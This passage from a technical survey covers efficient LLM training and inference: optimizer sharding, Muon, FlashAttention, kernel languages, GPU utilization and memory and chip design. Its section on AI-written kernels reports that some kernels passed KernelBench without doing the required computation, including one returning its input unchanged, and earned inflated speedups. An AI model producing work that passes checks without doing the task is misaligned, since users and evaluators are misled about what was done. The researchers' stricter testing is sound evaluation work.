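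DeepSeek-V3 applied the same principle inside its experts. It stored the inputs of an element-by-element function in FP8 and recomputed the output, which takes little compute. For V4, DeepSeek built software that lets developers mark individual arrays for recomputation and finds the smallest set of operations needed to restore each one. This helped with V4's new connections between layers, which carry four times as many numbers as ordinary ones. With recomputation and fused kernels, these connections add only 6.7% to the time of a pipeline stage.

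Training with Adam requires 16 bytes per parameter, and in plain data parallelism every chip holds all 16. Sharding reduces the memory each chip needs. The Zero Redundancy Optimizer (ZeRO) gives each chip a slice of the optimizer's data, and the chip updates only the weights in its slice and sends the results to the others. For a 7-billion-parameter model on 64 chips, this cuts the memory per chip from 112 GB to 29 GB. Traffic between chips stays the same, because each chip receives one gradient and one updated weight per parameter instead of two gradients. Sharding the weights and gradients as well cuts memory to 1.75 GB per chip but raises traffic by half, because the chips then have to fetch the weights for both the forward and the backward pass.

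Developers can combine sharding with narrower formats. DeepSeek-V3 kept Adam's two averages in BF16, which saved 4 bytes per parameter without a visible loss of quality. The survey *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes FP8-LM, a system that reduces the total from 16 bytes per parameter to 6.

### Muon

ZeRO works with Adam because Adam updates each weight using only that weight's own gradients. Muon, the optimizer DeepSeek used for most of V4, updates each weight matrix as a whole. It keeps one running average of the gradient, the momentum matrix *M*, while Adam keeps two averages. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that this halves the optimizer's state.

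Every matrix *M* has a factorization *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, in which Σ contains the singular values, the strengths of *M* in different directions. Muon replaces *M* with *UV*ᵀ, which is equally strong in every direction, so a few dominant directions can't crowd out the rest. It approximates *UV*ᵀ with Newton–Schulz iterations, which repeat the step

*M* ← *aM* + *b*(*MM*ᵀ)*M* + *c*(*MM*ᵀ)²*M*.

Each step changes a singular value σ to *a*σ + *b*σ³ + *c*σ⁵ and leaves *U* and *V* unchanged. DeepSeek's first eight steps use *a* = 3.4445, *b* = −4.7750 and *c* = 2.0315, which more than triple small singular values. The last two steps use 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which change a singular value of 0.9 to 1.002. The method suits accelerators because it consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications, and DeepSeek found it stays stable in BF16.

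*Muon* (2025) reports that the Muon optimizer reaches the same loss as AdamW, the common variant of Adam, with 48–52% of AdamW's FLOP. It cites similar findings for models of up to 4 billion parameters, so a twofold saving at V4's size is an extrapolation.

Muon conflicts with the usual sharding because *MM*ᵀ combines every row of the matrix with every other row, so no chip can compute it from a slice. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) points out that running the iterations on each slice separately gives a different result. If every chip processes the whole matrix instead, they all repeat the same work. *Dion* (2025) estimated the overhead for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, where processing one large matrix takes an H100 about a second. In theory, Muon adds 0.5% to the training time. With the software of the time, 1,024 chips would have duplicated the work, raising the overhead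 to about 500%.

DeepSeek avoided this by assigning whole matrices to chips. For the dense parts of V4, it balances the load so that no chip has more than five matrices, and pads the smaller shares, which adds less than 10% to memory use. The experts are easier to distribute because each one consists of small, independent matrices. The chips exchange the experts' gradients in BF16, which halves the traffic, but sum them in FP32, which avoids the kind of 16-bit summation that destabilized Nemotron 3 Ultra.

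Muon adds little computation to V4-Pro's training if no chip duplicates another's work. The model processes up to 94.4 million tokens per training step, so each of a layer's 384 experts receives up to about 1.5 million on average. Ten Newton–Schulz iterations on one of an expert's matrices take about 3.3 × 10¹² FLOP, or 1.7% of the arithmetic for training that matrix on those tokens.

Other developers have found similar solutions. *MatrixFSDP* (2026) keeps whole matrices on single GPUs and reduces the optimizer's time per step on 64 GPUs from 1.0–6.2 seconds to 6–160 milliseconds. Training as a whole becomes only 1.85 to 3.3 times as fast, because each step also includes the forward and backward passes. *DMuon* (2026) reports almost the same overhead as AdamW in production training.

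Assigning whole matrices to GPUs makes it harder to balance the load. In a test on 32 GPUs, *DMuon-2* (2026) found that balancing by the number of weights left the busiest GPU with 1.81 times the average work, slightly worse than 1.74 with no balancing. Processing time depends on a matrix's shape as well as its size, so *DMuon-2* measures each shape once on the chip before assigning the matrices.

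## Writing software that keeps the chip busy

In Hu's tests, FP4 training fell well short of the chip's peak speed, partly because the GPU also had to prepare and move numbers between multiplications. Overhead like this can make a model run slowly even when it has a compact cache, well-placed experts and low-precision numbers.

### How software wastes a chip's time

A GPU runs a model as a series of kernels, programs that usually carry out one operation each. A kernel reads its input from HBM and writes its result back, and the next kernel reads that result from HBM. Suppose one kernel adds a constant to every number in a 16-bit array, a second applies a simple function, and a third multiplies by a scale. Each kernel moves 4 bytes per number, 2 in and 2 out, so the three move 12 in total. A single fused kernel keeps the intermediate results on the chip and moves only 4 bytes per number. Memory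 bandwidth limits the speed of such simple operations, so fusing them makes them about three times as fast.

The server's ordinary processor, called the host, has to launch every kernel. If a kernel runs for 5 microseconds and the host needs 20 to prepare the next one, the GPU is idle three quarters of the time. This affects small models most because their kernels finish quickly. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on Romanian language models trained on four H100s, attributes the low utilization of its 160-million-parameter model mainly to overhead.

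A GPU also wastes time inside a kernel. It has separate units for multiplying matrices, computing functions such as exponentials, and copying data. If a kernel uses them one after another, most of them are idle at any moment.

### FlashAttention step by step

In a straightforward implementation of attention, one kernel multiplies queries by keys and writes the scores to memory. A second reads the scores, applies the softmax and writes the resulting weights. A third reads the weights and multiplies them by the values. For a text of *N* tokens, the scores and the weights each form a matrix with *N*² entries.

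Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, fused these steps into one kernel that never stores either matrix in HBM. The chip's fast memory is too small for all the scores, so the kernel works on small tiles. The original version kept one tile of keys and values on the chip while it went through all the queries, and it wrote updated outputs back to HBM each time. Since the second version, of 2023, the kernel has kept a tile of queries on the chip instead:

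1. It loads a tile of queries, for example 128 of them.
2. It loads a tile of keys and values and computes the scores for these queries and keys.
3. It updates a running result for each query and discards the scores.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for the remaining keys and values, then writes the output.

The softmax makes step 3 difficult, because it divides by a sum over all the scores and the kernel hasn't computed the later ones yet. For each query, the kernel therefore keeps the largest score so far, *m*, a sum of exponentials, *ℓ*, and an unfinished output, *o*. When a tile brings new scores *a*ₛ and values *v*ₛ, the new maximum *m*′ is the larger of *m* and the highest new score, and

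*ℓ*′ = e^(*m* − *m*′) *ℓ* + Σₛ e^(*a*ₛ − *m*′)

*o*′ = e^(*m* − *m*′) *o* + Σₛ e^(*a*ₛ − *m*′) *v*ₛ.

After the last tile, *o*/*ℓ* is the exact answer. Subtracting the maximum keeps the exponentials from overflowing.

An example is easier to follow with powers of 2 instead of *e*. Suppose the first tile has scores 1 and 3 with values 10 and 20, and the second has scores 4 and 2 with values 30 and 40. After the first tile, *m* = 3, *ℓ* = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 and *o* = 2.5 + 20 = 22.5. The second tile raises the maximum to 4, so the kernel halves *ℓ* and *o* before adding the new terms, which gives *ℓ* = 0.625 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.875 and *o* = 11.25 + 30 + 10 = 51.25. The output is 51.25 / 1.875, or about 27.3, the same as a base-2 softmax over all four scores at once.

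The table shows the memory traffic of separate kernels and of the four steps above, for one attention head with 1,024 tokens, 64 dimensions and 16-bit numbers.

| Data | Separate kernels | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 128 KiB | 128 KiB |
| Keys and values | 256 KiB | 2,048 KiB |
| Scores, written and read | 4,096 KiB | 0 |
| Weights, written and read | 4,096 KiB | 0 |
| Output | 128 KiB | 128 KiB |
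| Total | 8,704 KiB | 2,304 KiB |

FlashAttention reads the keys and values eight times, once for each tile of queries, but still moves only about a quarter as much data as the original method. If the repeated reads come from the GPU's cache, only 512 KiB moves to or from HBM, a seventeenth of the original traffic. The saving grows with the length of the text because the size of the score matrix grows with the square of that length.

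For training, the kernel stores only the softmax statistics and recomputes the scores in the backward pass. Dao and colleagues measured the forward and backward passes on an A100, with 16 heads of this size and a batch of 64 texts. The original version did 13% more arithmetic than separate kernels but cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 ms.

### What each chip generation changed

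| Version | Chip | Share of 16-bit peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (2022) | A100 | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | A100 | 50–73% |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | H100 | 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | H100 | up to 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | B200 | up to 71% |

Once memory traffic had been reduced, the arithmetic outside the matrix units became the next problem. The A100 performs 312 TFLOP/s in matrix multiplication but only 19.5 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so each ordinary operation takes 16 times as long. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) removed some of these operations by postponing the division by the softmax sum *ℓ* to the end, and spread long texts over more of the chip's processors.

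FlashAttention-2 ran on the H100 but made poor use of it. It made no explicit use of the chip's ability to run its matrix units and a new copying unit in the background while a program does something else. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) assigns some groups of threads to loading data and others to computing. Two computing groups take turns, so one multiplies matrices while the other works on its softmax. With heads of 128 dimensions, the softmax's exponentials take about half as long as the matrix multiplications, so the matrix units would be idle for at least a third of the time if the two never overlapped.

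FlashAttention-3 does not run on the B200, because NVIDIA replaced the matrix instructions it uses. Matrix multiplication for a 128 × 128 tile of scores also fell from 2,048 clock cycles on one of the H100's processors to 1,024 on one of the B200's, but the exponentials still take 1,024, so they now take as long as the multiplication. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) therefore moves 10–25% of the exponentials to the ordinary arithmetic units. To compute 2ˣ, the kernel writes the whole part of *x* directly into the exponent bits and uses a cubic polynomial to approximate 2 raised to the fractional part. The polynomial's error is below 0.01%, which hardly matters because rounding the result to BF16 introduces an error of up to 0.4%.

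The kernel also skips most rescaling. The reference value *m* cancels out of *o*/*ℓ*, so any choice of *m* gives the same answer. The kernel therefore updates *m* only when keeping the old value would make the exponentials more than 256 times too large.

FlashAttention-4 was up to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library. Newer versions of cuDNN use many of the same techniques and perform about as well. The B300 computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200, so it needs the polynomial less. Specialists are still finding improvements on the B200. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports a kernel that is 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average, but 1.5% slower in the forward pass when tokens can attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models.

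A good kernel may not suit every chip, even within one generation. According to *MpFA* (2026), attention kernels for NVIDIA's consumer Blackwell cards can't make full use of the data-centre version, which supplies data to its matrix units differently.

### Hand-written kernels, compilers and kernel languages

Engineers who want full control write kernels in CUDA C++, NVIDIA's programming language for GPUs. The work is slow and needs detailed knowledge of the chip. Compiling one FlashAttention-3 kernel takes 55 seconds, and a library may need hundreds of variants. Zadouri and colleagues wrote FlashAttention-4 in CuTe-DSL, which offers the same control from Python and compiles a kernel in 2.5 seconds.

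Using a compiler takes the least effort. The one in PyTorch, the most common framework for neural networks, can fuse simple operations automatically. But it is unlikely to produce something like the running softmax, because that changes the algorithm. PyTorch's FlexAttention tool combines the two approaches. A developer writes a few lines of Python that modify each score, for example by doubling it for nearby tokens, and the compiler builds them into FlashAttention-4.

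Triton and TileLang are small languages for writing new kernels without managing every thread. In Triton, the programmer describes operations on blocks of data, and the compiler decides how to arrange them in memory and divide them among threads. This is convenient, but the kernel runs slower if the compiler chooses badly. On the B200, FlashAttention-4 was 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast in the forward pass as a Triton kernel that already used B200-specific instructions.

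*TileLang* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the programmer more control. The programmer specifies which tiles to copy, multiply or sum and which level of memory holds them. The compiler then plans the threads, the memory layout and the overlap of copying with computing, and an expert can override any of these choices. On an H100, about 70 lines of TileLang reached up to 98% of the speed of FlashMLA, a hand-written kernel for the latent attention in DeepSeek's models. On AMD's MI300X, TileLang reached 95% of the speed of AMD's hand-written library. These are the developers' own measurements, and they don't cover Blackwell, the generation on which Triton fell far behind.

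### TileLang in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek-V4's new attention and layer connections would have produced hundreds of small PyTorch operations. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, fused kernels written in TileLang replaced most of them. DeepSeek also used TileLang to try out attention variants quickly.

Fused kernels finish sooner, so delays on the host are more noticeable. Before each launch, Python code normally checks that the arrays have the right type, shape and layout. DeepSeek had TileLang generate a small compiled launcher with each kernel to do these checks, which cut the time they take from tens or hundreds of microseconds to less than one. If each of V4-Pro's 61 layers launched ten kernels and the checks took 50 microseconds per launch, they would add 30 ms of host time to each step. At one microsecond per launch, they would add 0.6 ms. The actual gain may be smaller, because the host can prepare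 launches while the GPU is busy, and software can record a fixed sequence of launches and replay it.

DeepSeek also wanted to check new kernels against hand-written CUDA. Adding floating-point numbers in a different order can change the last bits of the result, so a small difference between two kernels' outputs isn't necessarily a bug. TileLang can keep the same order as the CUDA version, so that the outputs match bit for bit. DeepSeek describes its TileLang kernels as competitive in speed but gives no figures. It wrote the published version of its fused expert kernel in CUDA.

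### Utilization in recent training runs

Developers usually report model FLOP utilization:

utilization = tokens per second × training FLOP per token / peak FLOP/s.

The formula counts only the arithmetic the model needs, so recomputation lowers the result. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that a GPU's activity monitor can show a busy chip even when waiting for memory has lowered utilization.

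Meta's 38–43% utilization for Llama 3 in 2024 is still a good result. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21% and a peak of 31% in a phase that used up to 512 GPUs. In a later phase on 64 GPUs, utilization was only about 8%, which the developers attribute to data-dependent processing and masking. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for pre-training on B300s in steady operation. The average was 18% including the slow periods after restarts, so those periods reduced throughput by about a seventh. The largest American developers rarely publish such figures, and theirs may be higher.

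Matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the running time in Llama 3 405B and less than half in DeepSeek-V3, and H100s usually do it at no more than 85% of their peak speed. These two limits account for much of the loss, since they keep utilization from going much above 60% for Llama 3 405B or 43% for DeepSeek-V3. Idle pipeline stages, exposed communication and overloaded experts reduce utilization further. Recomputing the whole forward pass uses a quarter of the chip's arithmetic on repeated work.

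Utilization also depends on which peak speed it is measured against. *LLMQ* (2025) found that a large matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's L40S reached only three quarters of the advertised speed, so no training software could have come close to 100%. Hu measures FP4 training against the chip's BF16 peak, which is lower than its FP4 peak, so utilization can exceed 100%. By that measure, his BF16 run works out at 44% and his fastest FP4 run at 86%, but the same FP4 run reaches only 22% of the chip's FP4 peak.

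### Kernels written by AI systems

AI systems can now write many working kernels, but early reports of large speedups were inflated. The usual test is KernelBench, which asks a model to write faster kernels for 250 PyTorch programs. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on it. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, appeared to make the programs 1.43 times as fast on average, but under stricter rules its kernels ran at 0.88 times the speed of PyTorch.

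Most of the difference came from an unfair comparison. The original test ran PyTorch's 32-bit matrix multiplications without the GPU's matrix units, which any user can switch on with one line of code. Some kernels also passed without doing the required computation. One was supposed to replace negative numbers with zero but returned its input unchanged. It passed because the test inputs were all positive, and it scored a 374-fold speedup. Zhang and colleagues caught such kernels by also testing with negative, larger and smaller inputs. Among GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% needed more memory than PyTorch.

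Kernels with an average speedup below 1 can still be useful, because a developer can keep the fast ones and discard the rest. GPT-5.5's kernels ran faster than PyTorch on 52% of single operations and 65% of short chains of operations, but on only 32% of complete models.

What the fast kernels are worth depends on how much of the running time they cover. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, confirmed speedups for 22 of 56 kernels by GPT-5.6, with a median of 1.235 times. If an operation takes up a share *s* of the running time and becomes *σ* times as fast, the total time falls by

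*s* (1 − 1/*σ*).

Matrix multiplication and FlashAttention, which already have expert-written kernels, took 80–86% of inference time in two language models. The operations left for AI-written kernels took 9–17%, and Agarwal and colleagues project an overall gain of 1.3–2.5%. They project a gain of 8.6% for a recommendation model, where more of the time goes to operations that experts have optimized less. Newer AI models will probably write better kernels, but the gain for language models will stay small unless the new kernels also improve matrix multiplication and attention.

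Agarwal and colleagues found errors that KernelBench's check had missed. The check allows a fixed absolute error, and the correct outputs for 4 of 60 problems are so close to zero that an array of zeros passes. One kernel filled in only 0.3% of its output and was credited with a 283-fold speedup. The researchers noticed the error only because that speed was physically impossible.

More thorough tests help, but as *LARK* (2026) notes, they cover only the inputs tried. A formal proof would cover all inputs. ProofWright, an early system, can prove that a kernel uses memory and threads safely, but can prove that its results are correct only for simple element-by-element kernels.

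*Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes Baidu's entry in a 2026 contest for AI-written kernels on the B200. The AI agents wrote faster kernels when human experts gave them directions and reference code than when they worked alone.

### Moving a model to another chip

AI-written kernels probably reduce the work of getting a model running on another chip, because most of a model's kernels are simple and a slow but correct version is enough at first. Whether they also reduce the work of making the model run fast is much less clear. Speed depends mainly on matrix multiplication, attention and the exchange of data between the model's experts, and specialists had to redesign attention kernels even between generations of NVIDIA chips. The evidence is also indirect, because all three studies tested kernels on NVIDIA GPUs. On a chip with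 poor libraries, AI-written kernels could bring larger gains, but the AI would have fewer good examples to learn from.

Kernel languages also reduce the work, since TileLang can generate code for both NVIDIA and AMD chips. But its matrix multiplication relies on NVIDIA's library for NVIDIA chips and hand-written code for AMD chips, so someone still has to write that part for each new chip. DeepSeek has run its fused expert scheme on both NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend processors, but the code it released is for NVIDIA GPUs.

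The two approaches may work best together. When Agarwal and colleagues gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the same problems in two languages, it solved none in CUDA and 10.7% in Triton. Most of the CUDA attempts failed to compile because of errors in the surrounding setup code.

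## Changing the hardware to suit the models

Programmers can rewrite a kernel when a model changes, but they can't add memory or links to a finished chip. Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, explains in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that hardware takes much longer to develop than software, so Google has to plan each TPU for the demands it will face at release. Google based the two TPUs it introduced in April 2026 partly on a forecast from several years earlier that demand for inference would grow.

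### What a chip designer has to predict

Chip designers have to forecast the proportions of the work as well as total demand, because both change. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came out 21 months after V3 and stores 1/79 as much cache per token. A designer who sized a chip's memory for V3's cache would have badly misjudged the needs of this later model from the same laboratory.

The table lists some choices that a designer can't reverse later, with examples from two Google chips, TPU 8t (mainly for training) and TPU 8i (mainly for inference).

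| Fixed in the hardware | What the designer has to predict | Google's choice |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip memory | Size of the KV cache in use | 384 MB in TPU 8i, sized for reasoning models |
| Memory bandwidth relative to arithmetic | How much of the work is decode, and in what batch sizes | A third more bandwidth in TPU 8i than in TPU 8t, and a fifth less arithmetic |
| Number formats | How few bits models will tolerate | 4-bit arithmetic in both chips |
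| Links between chips | Which chips exchange data, and how often | Different network layouts for the two chips |

Much of the rest can stay programmable. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes a kernel language, Pallas, in which developers can write a new attention method for an existing TPU. A compiler adapts ordinary PyTorch or JAX code to the chip's network, so model developers don't have to. Optical switches also let operators change some of the connections between groups of chips.

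Special-purpose units are riskier because a change in the models can make them useless. Google's previous TPU, Ironwood, had four units called SparseCores for irregular memory lookups. Google kept SparseCore in TPU 8t but replaced it in TPU 8i with a unit that combines results from several processor cores.

### Why memory comes before arithmetic

Ma and Patterson argue that designers of inference chips have been improving the wrong resource, arithmetic. In early 2026, they knew of no GPU or TPU made only for language-model inference; manufacturers had adapted training chips, which have abundant arithmetic. Of the six trends they examine, including longer contexts, reasoning and mixtures of experts, only diffusion mainly requires more arithmetic. A diffusion model drafts all its output at once and then refines it, rather than decoding token by token.

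More memory bandwidth is expensive, however. By their figures, the price of an HBM stack, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, rose to 1.35 times its 2023 level by 2025. Taller stacks and denser chips are harder to manufacture and package. By contrast, ordinary DDR4 memory fell to 0.54 times its 2022 price per gigabyte by 2025, and to 0.45 times per unit of bandwidth. The HBM prices come from a 2024 Citi Research report, so those for 2025 must be forecasts.

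Memory chip density is also growing more slowly. Quadrupling a chip's capacity previously took three to six years, but manufacturers introduced 8-gigabit chips in 2014 and will have taken more than ten years to quadruple that capacity.

In 2026, unexpected demand raised the prices of all kinds of memory, including ordinary memory, which had been getting cheaper. Ma and Patterson still expect the prices of HBM and ordinary memory to diverge in the long run. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency forecast that the HBM shortage will last until at least the end of 2027. While the shortage lasts, a design that uses less HBM has an advantage even if its other parts cost more.

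### High-bandwidth flash

Ma and Patterson's first proposal is to stack flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives, in the same way as HBM. SanDisk proposed the idea, and SK Hynix later joined its development. The figures below are Ma and Patterson's rough estimates for one stack.

| | High-bandwidth flash | HBM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 512 GB | 48 GB |
| Read bandwidth | 1,638 GB/s | 1,638 GB/s |
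| Power | up to 80 W | 40 W |
| Delay before a read | microseconds | 10–100 nanoseconds |
| Smallest read | 4,096 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Write endurance | low | high |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's experts take up 0.82 TB, which would fill 18 HBM4 stacks but fit in two stacks of flash. Reading all of them from flash would take 250 milliseconds instead of 28, because the two flash stacks have far less combined bandwidth than the 18 HBM4 stacks. Flash therefore suits data that the chip reads occasionally, such as rarely used experts. Ma and Patterson also suggest using it to store large reference collections, such as a code database. They rule out the ordinary KV cache because constant writing would wear out the flash.

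Two 2026 studies tested whether flash could hold the cache after all. *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (Son, Park et al., 2026) simulated GPUs in which flash replaced seven or all eight HBM stacks. Each user had to receive a token at least every 0.1 seconds. With eight GPUs, flash allowed batches 1.3 to 5.3 times as large as HBM did. A single flash GPU could run Llama 3 405B or Llama 4 Maverick, while the HBM system needed at least four GPUs.

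The benefit depends on flash reaching its planned speed. Based on existing fast flash, Son and colleagues project only 0.35 TB/s per stack. Such a stack can deliver 35 GB in 0.1 seconds, about what one of their 36-GB HBM stacks holds, so most of the extra capacity is useless under that time limit. In their simulation, the slower flash often supported smaller batches than HBM, and up to 95% of its capacity went unused.

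Larger batches also don't raise throughput proportionally. With 16 GPUs and long texts, flash raised Llama 4's output per GPU by only 4.1% under a strict limit on the time per token and 14.8% with no limit, because HBM systems of that size already had enough memory for efficient batches.

Endurance is a harder problem. If a flash cell survives 100,000 writes, a stack that wrote continuously at the study's assumed 16 GB/s would last

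512 GB × 100,000 / 16 GB/s = 3.2 million seconds,

or 37 days. To survive a three-year warranty, it could spend only 3.4% of its time writing. In the Llama 4 simulations with flash alone, writing the caches of new conversations took 5–13.9% of the time. At full write speed, with wear spread evenly, that would exhaust the flash in nine months to two years. Son and colleagues likewise find that three years of use would exceed 100,000 writes in most cases, often by a large margin.

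Because its cache is compact, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would wear out the flash about 50 times more slowly than Llama 3 405B for the same number of tokens. But a model with such a small cache also gains less from extra memory, except for storing its weights.

Yu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing High Bandwidth Flash for LLM Serving*, kept the HBM and used flash as a second level of memory for older parts of the cache. They simulated AI agents, which often return to a conversation after using a tool. When the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 ran on one GPU and processed requests in order of arrival, they estimated that the flash would last 0.99 years. They then gave priority to requests whose earlier conversation was already in memory and kept 10% of the space free when admitting new ones. Fewer caches moved out and back in, and the estimated life rose to 13.63 years.

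Adding eight flash stacks to the eight HBM stacks shortened the whole job by 21% but increased energy use by 16%, compared with HBM alone under the same scheduling. Replacing four of the HBM stacks with flash made the job 6% slower, which supports Ma and Patterson's view that flash should supplement HBM.

The largest gain came with GLM-5.2, a mixture-of-experts model, on 16 GPUs. When Yu and colleagues made each conversation five times as long by repeating it, the best flash system finished in 87% less time. But the average time per output token rose from 151 to 217 milliseconds, so this system suits background agents better than people waiting for an answer. The assumed HBM stacks of 24 GB, half the size of the HBM4 stacks in the table, also favour flash. The simulator matched real HBM systems to within about 4%, but nobody could check its flash results against hardware.

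### Moving arithmetic closer to memory

Moving data uses far more energy than calculating with it. In Yu and colleagues' energy model, reading a 16-bit number from HBM takes 54 picojoules, while multiplying it and adding the result takes 0.38. Two of Ma and Patterson's proposals therefore shorten the distance between memory and the arithmetic units.

One approach, processing in memory, puts small processors on the memory chip. Ma and Patterson credit it with 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt, but they don't recommend it for data centres. Each processor works on a bank of only 32–64 MB, so programmers have to cut a model into pieces that rarely exchange data. One expert from DeepSeek-V3 takes 44 MB in 8-bit numbers, which would fill most of a 64 MB bank. The processors also take space from the memory, and logic made with the manufacturing methods for memory chips is slow and uses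 a lot of power.

Ma and Patterson prefer processing near memory, which keeps processor and memory on separate but neighbouring chips. Bandwidth per watt is only 2 to 5 times the usual figure, but each piece of the model can be 16–32 GB, enough for hundreds of V3's experts, and the memory can be an ordinary product sold at the usual price. Patel and Singh are more optimistic about processing in memory and call it the most promising near-term answer to the memory wall. They expect it to work alongside other accelerators, not replace them. Ma and Patterson's ranges are too rough to settle the disagreement.

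Three-dimensional stacking is a form of processing near memory that places the memory directly above or below the processor. Normally, all connections to memory run through the processor's edges, where space is limited, but vertical connections can use the processor's whole area. The simpler version puts arithmetic units in the chip at the bottom of an HBM stack. Its bandwidth is the same as HBM's, but moving data takes only a half or a third of the power. A custom stack could also provide more bandwidth.

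Heat is the main obstacle to stacking memory on a processor, because a stack has less surface to cool. Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor slowly, since decode does little arithmetic per byte. That works for older models but less well for DeepSeek's models. V3's latent attention performs about 240 FLOP for each byte of cache. To keep up with an HBM4 stack that delivers 2,048 GB/s, a processor under the stack would need 490 TFLOP/s, about half the 16-bit peak of an H100. A stack designed on the assumption that attention needs little arithmetic could therefore run one of the most memory-efficient attention designs poorly.

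### Shortening the routes between chips

The fourth proposal, low-latency interconnect, already has a commercial example in Google's TPU 8i. Earlier TPUs form a three-dimensional grid whose opposite edges are connected, called a torus. In a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, a message never has to cross more than half of each dimension, so the longest route is

4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops.

This works well when chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, as in training a dense model. But in a mixture of experts, any chip may have to send a token to any other. Google therefore chose a layout called Boardfly for TPU 8i. Four chips form a board, eight fully connected boards form a group, and up to 36 groups connect through optical switches. Data travelling between any two of the 1,024 active chips takes at most seven hops.

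Gupta and Mugazambi report up to 50% lower latency in communication-heavy work. The longest route falls from 16 hops to 7, but a typical message gains less because the average route in the torus is only about eight hops. The longest route still matters because an expert layer has to wait for its last message.

TPU 8i also has a Collectives Acceleration Engine, which combines results from several cores and cuts the on-chip delay of that step by up to five times. ServeTheHome, a hardware news site, reported from the 2026 Hot Chips conference that the engine sits beside the network hardware at the chip's edge. Ma and Patterson recommend the same placement. The chip shows that a manufacturer found the changes worth building, but it is not independent support for their argument, because both work for Google, which makes the chip.

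Ma and Patterson's more radical suggestion is to stop waiting for late messages and use an earlier result or made-up data instead. This would reduce delays, but it would be useful only if the model's answers remained good enough, so hardware designers would need to test it with model developers.

Developers can also change the network without designing a chip. DeepSeek connected each of the eight GPUs in a V3 training server to a separate network. Each network needs only two layers of switches, even in a cluster of 16,384 GPUs, where a single network would need three. Zhao and colleagues estimate the cost at $4,390 per connection, compared with $7,500 for a three-layer network. In a test on 2,048 GPUs, V3 trained as fast on this design as on a conventional network. An ordinary two-layer network can also connect that many GPUs, so the design saves money only in larger clusters.

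### What DeepSeek asked for

DeepSeek doesn't make its own GPUs, so it has published requests to companies that do. The 2025 requests in the table come from Zhao and colleagues, and the 2026 ones from *DeepSeek-V4*.

| Request | Year | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix units that apply block scales | 2025 | Available in NVIDIA's Blackwell |
| Separate units for communication | 2025 | Partly available in Google's TPUs |
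| One network within and between servers | 2025 | NVIDIA and Google still use two |
| Copying and adding data inside the network | 2025 | Partly available in NVIDIA's switches |
| Memory stacked on the processor | 2025 | Rubin and the TPUs still rely on HBM |
| Power for arithmetic, memory and links at full load together | 2026 | Hard to check from datasheets |
| Faster signals between GPUs | 2026 | Software can avoid part of the delay |
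| A cheaper activation function | 2026 | Mainly a choice for model designers |

The request for communication units arose because, during V3's training, some of each GPU's processor units had to forward, add up and convert data instead of computing. Google's new engine handles the adding and synchronizing but may not handle the rest. NVIDIA has long sold hardware for such group operations, but xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8* says it is unclear how many customers use it. Google's own teams are the main users of its TPUs, and they can more easily adapt their software to a special unit.

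DeepSeek also wanted one adapter that could pass data directly between the fast network inside a server and the slower one outside. Manufacturers have instead extended the fast network to more chips, connecting 72 GPUs in NVIDIA's racks and 1,024 active chips in a TPU 8i system. An expert layer that fits on the chips within one fast network no longer needs the slower one, but a training run that uses more chips still does.

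The 2026 request for faster signals concerns how tokens reach their experts. In DeepSeek's fused expert kernel, each GPU fetches data from the others, because signaling to a GPU that new data has arrived takes too long. The competing design by NVIDIA researchers sends data directly on existing GPUs, so faster signals would help but are not essential.

The exponentials and divisions in an activation function, the simple operation between an expert's matrix multiplications, can hold up the matrix units. DeepSeek proposes a function that uses neither, a change it can make without a chip maker's help. A chip maker could speed up the exponentials instead, as NVIDIA did in the B300, but changing the function would help on every chip. The new function would still need a training test to show that it doesn't make the model worse.

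Even where new hardware meets one of DeepSeek's requests, the request may not be the reason. Google was planning its 2026 TPUs years before Zhao and colleagues published their list. Both companies were probably responding to the same problems.

### Chips from model developers and chips for one phase

Google can coordinate its models and chips more closely than DeepSeek can. Its chip designers worked on TPU 8t and 8i with Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models.

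| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit speed (10¹⁵ operations/s) | 12.6 | 10.1 |
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
| Operations per byte from HBM | 1,930 | 1,174 |
| On-chip memory | 128 MB | 384 MB |

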